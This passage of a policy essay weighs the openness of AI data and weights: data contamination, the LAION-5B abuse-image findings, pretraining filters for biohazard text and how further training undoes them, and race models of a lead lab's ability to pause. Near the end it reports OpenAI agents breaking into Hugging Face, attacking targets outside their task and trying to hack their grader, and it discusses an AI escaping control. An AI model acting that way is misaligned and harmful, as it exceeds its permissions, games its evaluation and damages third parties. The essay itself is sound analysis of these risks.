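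Open data also lets outsiders check for contamination, which happens when training data includes benchmark questions and a model can score well by remembering the answers. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, published eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained models on it. They left a common-sense test called Winogrande out of one comparison because their training data included it. They also trained a model without the group of datasets that contained such exercises, and its scores hardly changed except on one test, and outsiders can repeat both checks.

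A researcher with the data can trace a bias in a similar way. If a model describes nurses as women by default, the researcher can count how often the training text describes them as women, change the balance, train a small model on the result and see whether the bias weakens. Kandpal and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why their models did badly at predicting how everyday situations continue. Their dataset had few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport, which other researchers had found to matter most for that test.

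Few outsiders can afford to reproduce a leading model, even with all its data. Kandpal and colleagues ran their comparisons by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of text, while the largest K2 model used more than 500 times as many tokens in its main training run. A university can afford small experiments, but they may not reveal behaviour that appears only in large models.

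For neglected languages, open data can save a small team years of collecting. The te reo Māori broadcaster, for example, could start from a public multilingual collection and add its own recordings. But openness helps only if somebody has collected data in the language. Kandpal and colleagues concentrated on English and filtered out other languages before training. Common Corpus, an open collection of about the same size, covers more languages and has much less English. Publishing can also harm the community that made the recordings, because a foreign company could use them to build a product and sell it back to the speakers.

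### LAION-5B

A German non-profit published LAION-5B, an index of billions of online images and their captions, for anyone to use. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image models on it. In September 2023 a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in a public dataset alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

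The Observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities and gave the links to law enforcement, according to another Fortune (2023) article. LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset just before the findings came out. It put LAION-5B back online in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*.

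The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million entries, so nobody would have found them by checking a sample. LAION had claimed to have rigorous filters. Even this small number matters, because a few such images may be enough for a model to produce many realistic new ones, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). If LAION had kept its index private, the researcher could not have noticed the keywords. Closed datasets may contain the same images, and outsiders cannot check.

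But openness also made things worse for the children in the images. The index could lead people to records of their abuse, and it had been public since 2022 by the time anyone reported the problem. LAION could correct only its own copy, so anyone who had downloaded the old version still had the links, and models trained on it stayed in circulation.

LAION could have avoided much of this harm by letting child-protection groups check the index before publication. Selected reviewers would not fully replace public access, since the warning came from someone who happened to notice a few words. But a publisher can invite both kinds of scrutiny by having specialists check a dataset before releasing it to the public.

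### Suppliers, users and the people described

A court judgment in a training set affects the judge who wrote it, the developer who trains a model on it, and a witness whose illness or debts it describes. Their interests differ, and the witness had no part in writing the judgment or training on it. Copyright protects writers, while privacy law protects the people they write about, so a dataset can be fair to one group and unfair to the other.

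Many writers object to the way developers have used their work. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people even a low wage for writing the text in a typical training set would cost billions of dollars. Authors and publishers have filed many lawsuits, and the number of websites blocking AI companies' data-collecting programs rose sharply in 2023. A developer that publishes its data gives these people the evidence they need to complain. Rights holders forced the removal of the Pile, an earlier open dataset, but they would find it harder to challenge a developer that trained on the same books in secret. The law can therefore punish openness more than copying, which helps explain why so few developers meet the Open Source Initiative's requirement for information about data.

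The Common Pile was an attempt to avoid this conflict by using only text that anyone may legally copy, change and share. Its 30 sources include research papers, old books, government documents and computer code. The main difficulty was "license laundering", in which someone reposts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues rejected several existing collections for this reason. For video transcripts, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, and for web pages they checked the 1,000 largest sites themselves. They admitted that some mislabelled text had probably got through.

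They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and did especially well at programming. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens of unlicensed text, was better at most tasks. The result shows that a developer can build a respectable small model without taking anyone's work against their wishes, but not that it could build a leading one. To train a second model on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times, so good openly licensed text was already running short.

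A licence is also weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Someone who put an open licence on a textbook in 2010 agreed to very broad reuse but probably never thought about language models, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged.

The people described in a dataset's text haven't licensed its release. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions and public chat logs going back to 2004. Its developers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with placeholders before training, but this doesn't hide names or the details of a divorce, and they also published the collection in a rawer form. Because the documents were already public, the dataset may expose a witness in a court case only a little more, but it does make facts from old court files easier to find, since a program can search the whole collection in minutes. The witness can also search it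 and ask for a correction, which is impossible with a closed dataset, although a correction won't change copies that other people have already made.

Patient records are too sensitive to release openly. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying health records in England, is a trusted research environment. Approved researchers run their programs where the records are held instead of downloading them, and only results that pass a check may leave. This protects most of patients' privacy while still letting researchers learn from the data. But it makes the work harder for outsiders to check, and waiting for approval burdens small teams. A model trained in such an environment can also memorise individual records, so exporting its weights may release some of that private data.

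### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Data on dangerous viruses usually poses the most risk to everyone who could catch the disease, rather than to any of these three. One way to protect the public is to publish a model's weights but leave the most hazardous material out of its training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program first searched each document for biological terms on a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. In a less strict version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

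To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers asked the models harmless questions on topics close to biological weapons. They had to choose the questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer got 46% right on the original multiple-choice test. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

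The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. But filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. No defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. These were also small models answering factual questions, which is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

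O'Brien and colleagues published the models and most of the data but withheld the text they had removed. They expected attackers to have the most trouble getting good material, since the biology, chemistry and hacking collections and tests behind their questions had cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied what happens when an attacker already has the material. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models got worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at other tasks. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about 80 dollars of computing, even in the largest model.

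The two results are consistent if filtering protects a model mainly while the missing data are hard to get. That would weaken the argument that a biological model's weights can be published because its developer filtered the data. Developers have sometimes made this argument, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Studies in 2026 also found that harmful data can pass safety screening, and *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that unwanted behaviour often survived the removal of examples showing it.

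### Graded access to biological data

In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous biological data after a conference at Asilomar, where scientists had debated the safety of genetic engineering 50 years earlier. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, worked out what such controls might look like. They sorted data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them:

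| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users whose access the provider manages and records |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, avoid detection or move between species | Users who have proved their identity |
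| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for their project, in a trusted research environment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand, in a trusted research environment |

The controls would apply only to new data. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted these protections because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and their refusals are hard to challenge.

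Restricting access to a small amount of data could make it safer to release models openly. If an attacker can't get the measurements needed to retrain a biological model, its developer has less reason to withhold the weights. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar access levels for the tools, but these controls stop working once anyone can download a tool.

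The proposal assumes, perhaps wrongly, that laboratory measurements of what viruses do will matter more than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expected this, but they noted that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences only. If those models keep improving, restricting new measurements will achieve less, and governments may be tempted to restrict much more. NTI considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough.

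*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the more immediate worry of delay in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But sharing data helps most in the first days of an outbreak, when nobody may know how significant it is. A safer rule would let laboratories share data on a new human disease at once and have the board review the decision afterwards.

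Controls in one country would also do little if a laboratory elsewhere published the same measurements. Even within the United States, agencies use incompatible agreements for sharing biological data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes replacing them with a single graded system. Secure computing is expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform. Without one, a small laboratory studying a local virus might have to give up the work, while a large company could comply easily.

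## Judging whether openness speeds up AI progress

The gains and harms weighed so far come from technology that already exists. Openness can also speed up or slow down the development of better technology. If five laboratories are all trying to stop large training runs from failing partway through and one publishes a solution, the other four can build on it instead of duplicating the work. But if every laboratory expects its rivals to get its solution for free, each may spend less on looking for one. Whether faster progress would be good is a separate question that depends partly on how much weight future generations get.

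### Static and dynamic efficiency

Suppose the solution costs 10 million dollars to find. It is worth 15 million to its discoverer if nobody else has it, and 8 million to each of the five laboratories, or 40 million in total, if they all use it. Once it exists, publishing it raises its total value from 15 to 40 million at almost no cost. Like the savings from open-weight models, this is a gain in static efficiency. But a laboratory that had to publish would expect to spend 10 million and earn only 8 million, so it wouldn't start. This is a problem of dynamic efficiency, which concerns whether people keep finding things worth sharing.

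Economists have discussed this conflict since Joseph Schumpeter's work of 1942. Monopolies keep prices high and exclude some users, but the hope of earning monopoly profits motivates firms to fund research. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow added that a firm without some market power can't capture the value of its basic ideas, because others can use them without paying. Bostrom thought that society could still benefit if openness slowed progress only slightly, since more people would use what already existed, but that a large slowdown would outweigh those gains, especially over long periods.

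### Why firms share anyway

Some research would continue even if nobody could keep a secret. A company has to do research to understand and use what others publish, so one that relied only on its rivals' papers would soon fall behind. The originator of an idea also has a head start while others learn to copy it. Boldrin and Levine make a more general version of this argument in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, which challenges the view that innovation depends on monopoly. An idea is useful only once it is part of a product or a trained person understands it, so its originator can charge for the first copies even without a patent. The head start is much shorter for a finished model than for a method, because any company with enough chips can host published weights almost at once.

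A firm can also profit from an idea that others copy if the idea makes something else it owns or sells more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. It earns more from its own deposits even if every other mining company copies the technique. In AI, Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges companies that prefer to run them on its cloud service.

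Publishing also helps a laboratory recruit, but this motive looks weaker now than when Bostrom wrote. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's staff numbers since late 2022, that AI companies almost double their headcount each year. The leading laboratories became more secretive over the same period, so secrecy can't have seriously hindered hiring, although they may have had to offer higher salaries.

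### How free innovation could slow growth

The economic model Bostrom cited as a warning comes from Saint-Paul's *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (2002). In the model, consumers value variety, and growth means a rising number of different products. Some inventors patent their products and sell them above cost. Others, the philanthropists, let anyone make their products, so these sell at cost. Each new product, patented or not, makes the next one easier to invent.

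In the model, adding philanthropists always raises growth at first but can lower it in the long run, even though they take no workers away from other jobs. Because free products are cheaper, consumers spend a larger share of their income on them, which reduces profits on patented products. Fewer people then invest in inventing patented products, and the lost paid inventions can eventually outnumber the free ones.

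The outcome depends largely on the mark-up, the percentage by which the price of a patented product exceeds the cost of making it. Below a mark-up of about 70%, free innovation always reduces long-run growth. Above that, it may increase growth, depending on the interest rate. In Saint-Paul's numerical example, the mark-up is 43% and the number of products grows by 1% a year when no one gives inventions away. By his formula, inventors who do so, equal in number to a thousandth of the workforce, would eventually reduce that growth rate to about 0.96%.

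Closed AI models probably have mark-ups above 70%. They sold for an average of $1.86 per million tokens in the summer of 2025, so a lower mark-up would mean that they cost more than $1.09 per million tokens to run, nearly five times the average price of open-weight models. In the economic model, a high mark-up means that customers don't regard other products as close substitutes, so a free product takes little business from a paid one. High mark-ups are less reassuring in AI, because a company may be able to charge a high price due to its model being a few months ahead, and a comparable open release can end that advantage.

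Saint-Paul thought his assumptions favoured free innovation. He assumed that free products suit customers as well as paid ones and never duplicate paid ones, and argued that dropping either assumption would make the results worse. But he also assumed that a patented invention helps later inventors as much as a free one. This is reasonable for patents, which describe how an invention works, but AI developers rely heavily on secrecy, and outsiders learn very little from a secret training method. His model therefore leaves out much of the benefit of publishing.

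Saint-Paul included this benefit in a later paper, *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks* (2003). Ten firms might each make one discovery a year, on average, with each discovery building on the last. Each firm then advances one step a year if they all keep their discoveries secret, and ten if they all share. A firm that shares loses some profit at first because its rivals catch up, but then all ten firms work on the next step and share what they find. Under some conditions, sharing is in each firm's own interest even if nobody punishes firms that keep secrets.

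The real gain would be less than tenfold, because firms sometimes discover the same thing. Saint-Paul also found that secrecy can always persist, since a firm that expects nothing in return has no reason to share. AI laboratories in 2016 behaved somewhat like the sharing firms, but the leading American ones have since become more secretive.

### Bostrom's conclusion and today's releases

Bostrom concluded that one developer's choice to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, while the effect of a general rule of openness was ambiguous. He was more confident in the first conclusion when the developer shared theory or better production methods than when it released a product that competed directly with commercial ones.

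That qualification matters more now than when he wrote it. A paper on how to train models more cheaply is the kind of openness he favoured. Publishing the weights of Kimi K3, a finished product that competes with Claude and GPT, is closer to the kind he had doubts about. The technical report that Moonshot published with the model fits his argument better.

More recent work supports his caution about general rules, though for a different reason. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer, a company that adapts the developer's model into a product, and a rival developer that arrives later. As the company learns to get good results from the first model, switching becomes less attractive. The first developer may therefore charge a low fee at first, so that the company gains this experience and stays. A law requiring full openness can make the rival's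 model so easy to adopt that the first developer gives up on keeping the company as a customer and charges a high fee while it can. The company then adapts the model less, and society can end up worse off.

This "openness trap" can disappear if the company's experience is just as useful with the rival's model. The analysis also assumes that the quality of the developers' models is fixed, so it shows how a rule might affect prices and adaptation, but not whether developers would spend less on research.

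### Why companies publish weights

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several commercial reasons why Chinese laboratories publish weights. The attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed startups that an open release could help them attract investors and staff. The laboratories also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, so they lose less by letting other companies host their models. People who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. The Chinese government has allowed these releases so far, but Webster thinks it has not decided how to balance openness against security.

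These companies are therefore unlike Saint-Paul's philanthropists, who invent whether or not it pays. Jamison and Yu estimate that openness costs developers more than it earns them in the short term, which suggests that the companies are investing in later income. Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts are one way to collect some of that income. If chips became plentiful or investors lost patience, the companies might stop publishing.

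Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without publishing the weights. OpenAI moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but kept its best models closed. In these few cases, companies mostly opened models when they were trying to catch up or when their income came from something else.

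There is little evidence on how openness affects investment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted that few studies had looked specifically at the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and research budgets with and without open rivals would be even harder to compare. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares fell around the announcement of K3, which is consistent with free models reducing other developers' profits. But both companies publish weights themselves, so open models may be crowding out one another. Saint-Paul's mechanism also requires paid inventors' profits to fall, and the growing use of the leading closed models on OpenRouter suggests that their developers' profits may not have fallen. Crowding out therefore looks weak at the frontier so far, although closed developers might have invested even more without open competition.

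People do build on open models, however. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone. Most derivatives probably serve a particular use and do little to advance the frontier, so this count is better evidence of wide adoption than of faster research.

### How much progress comes from ideas

If progress came entirely from more computing power, publishing ideas would hardly affect its speed, because reading a paper doesn't give developers more chips. The more progress depends on better methods, the more sharing them matters.

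For the largest models, the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. The same review cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, meaning that developers need that much less computing power each year for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. The two kinds of growth multiply, so we can measure their shares with logarithms. At sixfold, the share due to algorithms is

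ln 6 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 6) ≈ 0.53,

or 53%. At twofold it is only 30%.

Algorithmic progress seems to have contributed a larger share of the gains in Anthropic's recent models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but training compute growing fivefold a year would have increased 125-fold in three years.

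Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because Kaplan was arguing about how to regulate the pace of AI and the company wants the law to cover models trained with less computing power. But Anthropic also acts as if its ideas were valuable to rivals. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

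*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), an earlier study, found a smaller role for ideas at the frontier, where better techniques did less to advance performance than they did to make smaller, cheaper models perform well. Below the frontier, shared techniques and individual companies' secrets contributed about equally to efficiency. So if the leading laboratories publish less, weaker developers may lose one of their main sources of improvement, even if progress at the frontier hardly slows.

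The most important ideas also seem to be few, and so far their discoverers have published them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from an older design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Google researchers published the first advance, and DeepMind researchers published the second. If either company had kept its discovery secret, other laboratories might have taken years to find it.

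But these gains depend heavily on scale. A decade of algorithmic progress may have made a training run of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an estimated 22,000 times for leading models. A university with a few chips may therefore gain much less than Google from the same papers.

Ideas also need testing, which is one reason why Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple formula for this:

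progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If suggestions from other laboratories halved the labour a team needed, it would progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If those laboratories also published their test results, including the failures, the team could skip many experiments. Halving both the labour and the experiments it needed would double its speed. The exponents are rough, but the example shows why a detailed account of what did and didn't work can speed up research more than a clever proposal.

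Data may matter even more than design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they tested the results on fairly easy questions, so the ratio could differ at the frontier. Still, most developers of open-weight models keep their data recipes secret, and may be withholding what would help other researchers most.

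*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, much faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Shared ideas probably contributed to this, but helping followers catch up does not necessarily advance the frontier. The frontier advances faster when the leader learns something new, and a leader that keeps its own research closed can still read everything that open laboratories publish. Papers from Moonshot or DeepSeek may therefore speed up Anthropic and OpenAI a little, but a full account of how Anthropic trained its best model would probably speed up nearly everyone else much more.

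## Judging the effect on competition and the ability to slow down

If Anthropic published a full account of how it trained its best model, its rivals would also be closer behind. Bostrom thought this narrower gap mattered more than the extra speed. He expected a little more openness to change the pace of AI only modestly, but worried that it could leave the leading developer unable to pause to make its system safe.

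### Losing the option to pause

If all developers had the same algorithms and code, they would differ only in data and computing power, so more of them would be close to the frontier. Bostrom thought this would matter most in the final stage of a race to build AI more capable than people. Some of the work of controlling such a system may depend on its details and so be impossible to finish until the rest of the system exists. In that case, the leader would have to pause improvements to its AI while it completed the controls.

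His example was safety work that takes six months after the AI is otherwise ready. Suppose the closest rival would skip this work. A developer with a twelve-month lead can do all of it and still have six months left, enough to repeat a test that fails. With a six-month lead, it finishes just as the rival's system is ready, so any setback lets the rival launch first. With a three-month lead, the rival's system is ready when the leader is halfway through the safety work. The leader must either launch before then, with at least half of the work undone, or keep working while the rival launches a system without controls.

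Openness therefore does the most damage when it cuts the lead to less than the time the safety work takes. If that work takes six months, cutting the lead from twelve months to three removes the option to pause for it. Cutting the lead from four months to three does much less harm, because the leader couldn't have finished the work in time anyway.

More rivals also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. Ten developers will also find it harder than two to agree to wait.

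A similar problem arises if safety makes an AI worse at its job. Bostrom imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that used the safe system would lose its lead. A developer far ahead could use it for a time, until its researchers found a control method that slowed it less or governments agreed to prevent the launch of unsafe systems anywhere.

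### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a small mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

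A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. Trimming therefore gains it εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, at

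s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These percentages show that extra teams and extra hostility both make the race more dangerous, and that two teams on fairly good terms may take no risks. They aren't forecasts, since μ = 1 is an arbitrary choice.

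In the model, openness would let more teams compete and would narrow the differences in their ability, which means a lower μ. With two teams at hostility 1, halving μ raises the risk from 50% to 75%. But openness might also reduce hostility. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust, and Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. Hostility would have to fall a lot to offset the added risk. If openness raised the number of teams from two to five, hostility would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk at 50%. If openness also halved μ, hostility would have to fall to 0.2.

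More teams don't always make things worse in the model. If each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When ability matters much more than recklessness, this can outweigh the added competition. At μ = 5 and hostility 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. (The model also has a surprising result about information, which bears on what developers disclose about their systems.)

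Much of this depends on the assumption that only the first AI matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If finishing second still has considerable value, a team loses less by being careful, just as it would if the teams were less hostile to each other.

The model also assumes that caution always slows a team down, but in 2026 recklessness sometimes did too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. On the other hand, the model assumes that teams know exactly how much danger they are creating, and a real team that thinks its system is safer than it is will take more risk than the equilibrium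 suggests. It also leaves out binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues thought that friendlier teams might manage to make them.

### Whether followers can close the gap

As Bostrom noted, early openness does little harm if the ideas would have spread before the critical stage anyway. By that reasoning, Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 did not reduce anyone's lead in 2026. Publishing a training method now could shrink a developer's lead if the critical stage comes before the method would have leaked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, developers can no longer assume that their secrets would have years to spread before the critical stage.

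The essayist Scott Alexander had a different reason for changing his mind. In 2016 he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that these critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. Training and computing power turned out to matter far more than they had assumed. He argues that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it. That is slightly too strong, since anyone can fine-tune a model, but fine-tuning falls far short of building a better successor. Alexander expects open-weight models to stay about six months behind closed ones, which would give the developers of closed models time to warn of a danger and prepare for it.

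danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, adds that the leading companies' internal models are further ahead than their public ones. In the post, smaller laboratories can't use open-weight models to start a cycle of AI improving itself, because the research and training would need too much computing power. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

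A leader with more computing power may be able to slow down even after its ideas have spread. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With equally capable AI, that laboratory might do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its counterpart's pace with roughly 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use some of the rest on safety. But this advantage wouldn't make up for a safe system that ran a hundred times slower, and it wouldn't help against another American company with just as many chips.

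The closest rival is usually another closed developer, as OpenAI showed when it matched Mythos Preview's network attack within weeks. If Anthropic had stopped for six months in April 2026, OpenAI would have overtaken it long before Moonshot or Z.ai did, so a ban on open weights would not have given Anthropic the option to pause. But if the closed developers all agreed to pause, the open-weight developers would become the closest rivals. The pause could then last roughly as long as their lag of four to seven months, which might be just enough for six months of safety work.

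The pause might last somewhat longer than that, because followers learn from leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders released nothing new. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but could not take them past it.

The effect also depends on who publishes. When Moonshot releases a model, other followers catch up with Moonshot, so the group behind the leaders gets larger and more closely matched, but the leaders lose little of their lead. If OpenAI or Anthropic released its best model, every follower would immediately catch up with that company, at least until it brought out something better. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against openness by the leaders than against the open releases of 2026, nearly all of which came from followers.

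### Outside help with safety

Openness helps with control only if it speeds up safety work more than other work. Supporters often argue that it lets outsiders make a system safer, but Bostrom pointed out that it also lets them make the system more powerful, so the two effects could cancel out. He thought openness might still favor safety work, because outsiders can correct a developer's false confidence and may care more about safety. He compared the dispute to one in biology, where epidemiologists questioned whether it was wise for some flu researchers to make viruses more transmissible to study them.

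He also saw reasons for doubt. Researchers already share much of their safety work, so further openness would help it less than it would help other AI research. Safety work may be harder to divide among people scattered around the world. Outsiders might prefer to make an AI more powerful because that is more fun or shows off their skill better. If a developer were exceptionally careful, newcomers would on average care less about safety than its staff.

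Even if openness helps safety work more than any other work, it may leave the leader worse off. Suppose the safety work would take six months and the leader is eight months ahead, so it has two months to spare. Opening its system brings in enough outside help to finish the work in four months but cuts its lead to five, leaving one month to spare. The leader would have done better to get the help without giving its rivals the model.

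This became a public dispute in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter in which they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open-weight models let many people examine them, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later. It agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen some competition, but said that the opposite of the claim about safeguards was at least as likely, and that testing before release should settle such questions. Anthropic and many of the signatories have opposing financial interests in this dispute, since those signatories profit from the use of open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's.

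Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that good scientists will be able to work at the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. He thinks this would make AI less safe and less innovative. However, a company can give some outsiders access without a public release that would also give rivals the model. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. But the company admits only a small number of people, and a public release would also reach researchers it would never have thought to invite.

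### Many AIs as a safeguard

A close race may be safer in one respect. If people in many countries had AIs of similar ability and one escaped control, the others could help contain it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi makes the related point that a variety of models may help keep everyone from falling into a single way of thinking.

Bostrom found this unconvincing as an argument for openness, because openness makes developers more likely to build on the same code. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw in their controls, all ten would be flawed only once in ten billion cases. If all ten were copies of one published model, the chance would be 10%. Real models fall between these two cases. Many are adaptations of Qwen, and developers who train on another model's answers may copy its faults.

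A variety of AIs would not necessarily side with humans either. Bostrom observed that having many competing modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Different AIs can also interact unexpectedly, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" of American share prices. He added that if having many AIs does help, a single developer could build several and balance their abilities, though they might well share flaws.

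An incident in 2026 gave some support to his doubts. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. There were many agents, and they helped one another instead of keeping one another in check. But they all came from one company, so we can't infer how AIs from different developers would treat one another.

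A balance between AIs might not last either, as Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If two AIs both double in power every year, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if the more powerful one grows at a faster rate, its lead keeps increasing, and a sudden breakthrough could leave the other unable to catch up.

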